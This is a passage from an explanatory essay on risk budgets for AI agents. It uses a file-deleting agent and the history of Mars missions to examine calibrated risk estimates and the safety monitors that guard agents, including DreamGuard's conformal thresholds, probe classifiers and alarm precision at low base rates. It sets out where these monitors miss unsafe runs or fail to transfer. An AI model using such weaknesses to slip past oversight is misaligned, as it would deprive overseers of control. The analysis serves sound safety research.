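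### Planning directly from samples

The scenario approach, mentioned earlier as an alternative to convex approximations, needs no separate probability for each action, only a plan that works in N random scenarios. Calafiore and Campi worked out in 2006 how large N has to be. Suppose the plan has d adjustable quantities and the problem is convex. With confidence 1 − β, the plan's probability of failing in a new scenario is then at most ε if

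N ≥ (2/ε) ln(1/β) + 2d + (2d/ε) ln(2/ε)

In 2008 Campi and Garatti replaced this with a tighter condition:

sum from i = 0 to d − 1 of C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N. With one adjustable quantity it becomes (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, the same condition as in the test above. For 95% confidence, the two formulas require:

| Limit on failure | Adjustable quantities | Samples, 2006 formula | Samples, 2008 condition |
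|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 270 | 59 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 21,196 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 158,030 | about 15,700 |

With one adjustable quantity, raising confidence from 95% to 99.9999% takes only 4.6 times as many samples. Making the limit ten times lower, however, takes about ten times as many.

The plan is also more cautious than it would be if the error distribution were known. For a 5% limit, the vehicle with a position error of 10 metres needs a margin of 16.4 metres if the error is known to be Gaussian. Without that knowledge, a planner with 59 samples has to use the largest sampled error, which is typically about 22.7 metres. The extra six metres are reasonable because they remove the need to assume a Gaussian error.

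The guarantee holds only if the samples are independent and come from the conditions in which the plan will run. It also requires a convex problem, and a choice between deleting and archiving is not convex.

### Guarding against a wrong distribution

A planner can also require its plan to be safe under a whole set of distributions. Geng and Xie call this an ambiguous chance constraint, and it is the basis of distributionally robust optimisation:

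P(f(x, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε for every distribution P in the set 𝒫

The cost depends on how large the set is. If the designer trusts only the mean and the standard deviation σ of the vehicle's error, the margin has to be σ√((1 − ε)/ε), compared with σΦ⁻¹(1 − ε) for a Gaussian error. With σ at 10 metres:

| Limit on failure | Margin if the error is Gaussian | Margin for any error with this mean and σ |
|---|---|---|
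| 5% | 16.4 m | 43.6 m |
| 1% | 23.3 m | 99.5 m |
| 0.1% | 30.9 m | 316 m |

When the risk limit is strict, guarding against every possible shape of distribution is impractical. Guarding only against distributions close to the estimate is less demanding. One version assumes that the true probability of any event differs from its estimate by at most ρ, so to meet a limit of ε, the planner must keep the estimated risk at or below ε − ρ. If ρ is one percentage point, a 10% limit shrinks to 9%, but no plan can meet a 0.1% limit because its estimated risk would have to be negative.

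For the deletion agent, suppose that records show 10 failures in 10,000 earlier routine deletions. The estimated risk is 0.1%, but the data are compatible with a risk of up to about 0.17% at 95% confidence. A planner that uses the higher figure can make 58 deletions within its 10% budget, compared with 81 before. It loses 23 deletions because it has only 10,000 records, and a longer record would reduce that loss. Neither figure is reliable if the backup system has broken since the records were collected.

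### How one error affects three rules

Errors in the estimates affect soft suppression, a shield and a planner differently. The table shows the true whole-run risk for the original 100 requests when each method uses wrong estimates. Soft suppression uses the exponent of 218, the shield uses a 1% threshold, and the planner uses a 10% budget.

| Estimates | Soft suppression | Shield | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
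| All correct | 10.4% | 7.7% | 9.5% |
| Doubtful files put at 0.9%, true risk 2% | 25.5% | 38.4% | 11.3% |
| Routine files put at 0.1%, true risk 0.2% | 16.5% | 14.8% | 16.5% |

In the second row, the shield does worst because all 20 doubtful files move to the wrong side of its threshold. Soft suppression deletes 56% of them instead of 10%. With an exponent of 1, the same error would raise that share from 89.8% to only 89.9%, but that is because the method barely uses the estimate at that setting. The planner exceeds its risk budget only slightly, since it has room for just two doubtful files after the routine deletions. In the third row, no method has any protection, because the same mistake applies to every routine file and the errors add up instead of averaging out.

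A planner looks for the actions with the lowest estimated risk, so it also tends to pick those whose risk is underestimated. Suppose 100 files each have a true risk of 1%, but half are estimated at 0.5% and half at 1.5%, so that the average estimate is correct. The planner still fills its 10% budget with 20 files from the first group, for a combined true risk of 18.2%. A shield with a 1% limit per file would allow all 50 files in that group, for a combined true risk of 39.5%.

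Systems with learned or priced budgets can exceed their limits when the estimates or charges are wrong. The amount by which ProSh can exceed its budget grows with the error of its cost critic, and wrong charges pushed the simulated purchasing fleet past its limit.

### Are estimates of agents' behaviour calibrated?

A risk estimate is calibrated if events with a stated risk of 2% happen 2% of the time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the usual measure, the expected calibration error:

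ECE = E[ |P(Y = 1 given c) − c| ]

where c is the stated probability and Y is 1 if the predicted event happens. The survey calls the evidence on language models mixed. It also points out that a constant guess can be perfectly calibrated without being informative. For the deletion agent, that guess would be 0.48% for every file. A 1% shield would then allow all 100 deletions. A planner would choose 20 files at random and stay within its 10% budget, but it would gain 20 instead of 81. For a planner, calibration protects the budget, while telling files apart is what makes the budget useful.

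*Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports encouraging results for language models that estimated how often an AI agent would succeed at cybersecurity tasks, given the results of other agents. Their calibration errors were between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the agent outperformed every agent in the examples. These estimates could help an organisation compare threats, but they concern what agents can do, not how often agents cause harm. Even the smallest of these errors, 1.6 points, is sixteen times the whole risk of a routine deletion.

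*PreAct-Bench* (2026) is closer to the problem, since it tests whether models can predict an unethical action from the beginning of a run. It estimates the probability by sampling several predictions from the model and counting how many are of harm. With 20 samples, the smallest nonzero risk it can report is 5%. The benchmark also measures how often an alarm is correct when 8% of requests are malicious, roughly the share in real use. Alarms are correct less often when harm is rarer. If a monitor catches 90% of harmful cases and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, 44% of its alarms are correct at a base rate of 8%, but fewer than 1% are correct at a base rate of 0.1%.

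Other monitors read a model's internal activity. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) argues that such a signal is not a probability of failure, because its meaning depends on what the agent sees and which actions are available. In an experiment in *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026), a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, ranked every unsafe case above every safe one. But with a threshold inherited from another setting, its balanced accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. Resetting the threshold with 24 labelled examples raised this to 97.2% on new cases. This correction is easy when labelled examples exist, but rare irreversible failures provide very few.

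Even a well-calibrated estimate may not be enough to choose an action. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied monitors that could let an agent continue, hand its task to an expert or quit. The tasks were simulated household chores, so the failures were ordinary ones. Recalibrating a confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the decisions at all. Among cases with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%, and the score could not distinguish between them.

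When Zhang and colleagues trained the monitor to predict the value of intervening instead, the average loss compared with the best choice fell from 0.51 to 0.09. Similarly, for the deletion agent, a 2% risk from deleting a file is a good reason to archive it when the archive has room, but a much weaker one when archiving carries a 1.5% risk. A budget still depends on the probability itself, so an owner needs calibrated estimates for both options.

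### DreamGuard's calibrated thresholds

In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) calibrate when a monitor intervenes. Their guard is a small neural network that keeps a running summary of what an agent has done. Before each action, it predicts the next state and gives one score for immediate harm and another for danger that is building up. It blocks the action if the first score is too high, and holds it if a combination of current and recent scores is too high.

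The thresholds come from recorded safe runs:

1. Find the highest score in each of n safe runs.
2. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest.
3. Set the threshold at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, or at the highest score if that position is beyond the end of the list.

Here α is the share of safe runs in which the owner will tolerate a false alarm. If there are enough recorded runs and new safe runs resemble them, the false-alarm rate will be at most about α on average. This method, split-conformal calibration, needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

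The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed harm, so even a guard that gave random scores could have it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) similarly finds that calibrating a single threshold is simple and effective, but warns that the quality of the signal limits how well the monitor can work.

Lin and colleagues calibrated the guard on SafetyDrift, the office and technical tasks described earlier, and kept the same thresholds for three other benchmarks:

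| Benchmark | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |

False alarms were eight times as common on AgentDojo as on SafetyDrift, so the calibration did not carry over well. The SafetyDrift percentages are consistent with a test of 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs, in which the guard missed one unsafe run and wrongly interrupted one safe run. One miss in 27 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 16%.

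In a live test with an agent based on GPT-5.1, the guard raised the share of unsafe cases handled safely from 18.75% to 72.92%. The share of harmless tasks completed fell from 94.23% to 90.38%, and each check took about 25 milliseconds. The closest competitor completed as many harmless tasks and handled 66.67% of the unsafe cases safely, three fewer of the 48 cases than the guard. This is a good practical result, but α was 0.6 in this test, so the formal guarantee would have allowed false alarms in 60% of safe runs.

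An owner with a risk budget needs a limit on misses instead. The same method can set one from recorded unsafe runs, but it needs at least 99 of them to limit misses to 1%, and 999 for 0.1%. The owner also has to know how often unsafe runs occur. In the live test, 27% of unsafe cases got through. If 1% of a company's runs were unsafe in the same way, 0.27% of all runs would end in harm, and the chance of at least one harmful run in 100 would be about 24%.

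### The Mars rovers' landing thresholds

Even perfect estimates would leave the question of how much risk to accept. The landing thresholds mentioned earlier, 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity, show one way to settle it. Ono and colleagues call them probabilities of safe landing, but according to Knocke, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, in *Mars Exploration Rovers Landing Dispersion Analysis*, they were more exactly probabilities that the landing would stay within the limits of the spacecraft's design. The team calculated this as

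P(within limits) = sum over terrain types i of P(landing on type i) × P(within limits on type i)

For Spirit's landing site, the second probability was 97.6% on the cratered plains, 89.4% on rougher ground and zero in areas with steep craters or dangerous winds. A review in March 2003, before either launch, approved the two thresholds. An estimate at or above the threshold counted against another course correction, but the controllers also weighed several other factors. The final estimates were 97% for Spirit and 99% for Opportunity.

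Knocke and colleagues put the uncertainty of the terrain figures at about two percentage points, which is more than Opportunity's entire remaining risk of 1%. The figures also exclude the risk of faulty workmanship and software errors. Harwood (2004) reported in *Spirit's landing more dramatic than first thought* that Spirit's parachute opened about a mile lower than expected. Both rovers landed safely, but two successes are weak evidence for the estimates, because they would happen 87% of the time if the true probabilities were 91% and 96%, and 64% of the time if both were 80%.

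The calculation was still useful for comparing options. In July 2003 it led the team to move Spirit's target by about 2 kilometres to reduce the risk. Comparisons can be sound even if the absolute figures are wrong, because many errors affect both options equally. The more hazardous site had the lower threshold, which suggests the limits partly reflected what each site could offer.

### Dividing the risk of contaminating Mars

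Space agencies also shared a risk budget among many missions. Microbes from Earth could grow on Mars and permanently confuse the search for life there, so from the 1960s the agencies set limits on the probability of contamination.

The first figure came from what engineers could achieve. According to NASA's history *When Biospheres Collide* (2011), L. D. Jaffe estimated at a 1962 conference that the best sterilisation methods could reduce the chance of a microbe surviving on a spacecraft to 1 in 10,000, and the participants adopted this as their goal. In 1964 COSPAR, the international Committee on Space Research, set the same limit on the probability that a lander carried even one living organism. The historical literature does not record why COSPAR chose this limit, according to a 2012 US National Academies report on icy bodies.

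A 1965 plan assumed 60 landers. If every surviving microbe had contaminated Mars, a risk of 1 in 10,000 per lander would have added up to 0.6%. COSPAR therefore also adopted a limit of 0.1% for the whole period of biological exploration. The National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006) dates this agreement to 1969. The United States and the Soviet Union each received 0.044%, and all other countries together received 0.012%.

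A NASA official then divided the American share among missions, based on their type and how many similar ones were likely to follow. The two Viking landers started with 0.0072% each. After several successful Mariner missions, the landers' combined share rose from 0.0144% to 0.02%. The increase was sound if the Mariners had taken less risk than their shares allowed. If it was made only because nothing had gone wrong, it repeated the racetrack driver's mistake of restoring the risk budget after surviving the first curve.

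The budget helped by making the risks of separate missions add up to an agreed total and by giving engineers a reason to study each source of contamination. For example, to find out whether they had to sterilise a five-ton engine, they put microbes into smaller engines, fired the engines and counted the survivors.

### Multiplying factors that nobody knows

The weak point was the calculation of each mission's risk, which multiplied six factors:

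P(contamination) = N₀ × R × P_S × P_I × P_R × P_g

N₀ is the number of microbes on the spacecraft before sterilisation and R is the fraction that survive it. The other factors are the probabilities that a microbe survives the flight, reaches the surface, escapes from the spacecraft and grows on Mars.

Several of these were very uncertain. Estimates of the number of microbes on a Viking-type landing capsule ranged from 100,000 to 1 billion. Estimates of P_g, the probability of growth, varied by up to ten orders of magnitude between 1964 and 1978. With so much uncertainty, engineers could not work out how much sterilisation was needed, even though the budget was exact. Suppose a lander carries 300,000 microbes, all of which would survive the journey and escape, and has a budget of 0.01%. If P_g is 1, sterilisation has to cut their number by a factor of three billion. If P_g is one in ten billion,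 the lander meets its limit without any sterilisation.

Critics used the same uncertainty to argue that the limits were pointless. *Contamination of Mars* (Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg, 1967) replied to two papers urging COSPAR to abandon its standards. One argued that microbes had almost no chance of escaping or growing, and the other that Soviet spacecraft might already have contaminated Mars. The second argument is a problem for any shared budget, because members have less reason to stay within their shares if they believe someone else has already caused the harm.

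In 1978 a committee of the National Research Council reluctantly supplied values for P_g, but no mission to Mars used them. In 1984 COSPAR replaced the probabilistic system with categories based on destination and mission type, although it kept some numerical limits.

The old method remained in use for the icy moons of the outer solar system until 2012, when the National Academies advised against it there too. Their committee said planners should multiply such factors only if they know the factors' values and variation and can show that the factors are completely independent. Dependence between factors can matter as much as not knowing their values. If heat and radiation each kill 99% of microbes, multiplying the survival rates gives an estimate of one survivor in 10,000. But if the same hardy spores survive both, the actual figure is one in 100.

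The committee proposed seven yes-or-no questions instead, such as whether the destination lacks liquid water or any chemical element that life needs. A single "yes" exempts a mission from further measures. If every answer is "no", engineers must heat the whole spacecraft to more than 110°C for 30 hours.

These questions are easier to answer and check than a product of six guesses, but one still requires judging whether the chance of reaching a habitable environment within 1,000 years is below 1 in 10,000. Because one "yes" is enough, a dangerous mission also has seven chances to pass by mistake. If each answer had a 1% chance of being a wrong "yes", the chance of wrongly passing the mission could be as high as 7%.

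This history is a strong argument against a numerical budget when a key factor is almost unknown, but a much weaker one when the owner can measure the risks. Testing how well microbes grow on Mars would have risked the contamination that the budget was meant to prevent. The deletion agent's owner can get at least a rough estimate of most of the risk by hiding files for a few months and counting the complaints.
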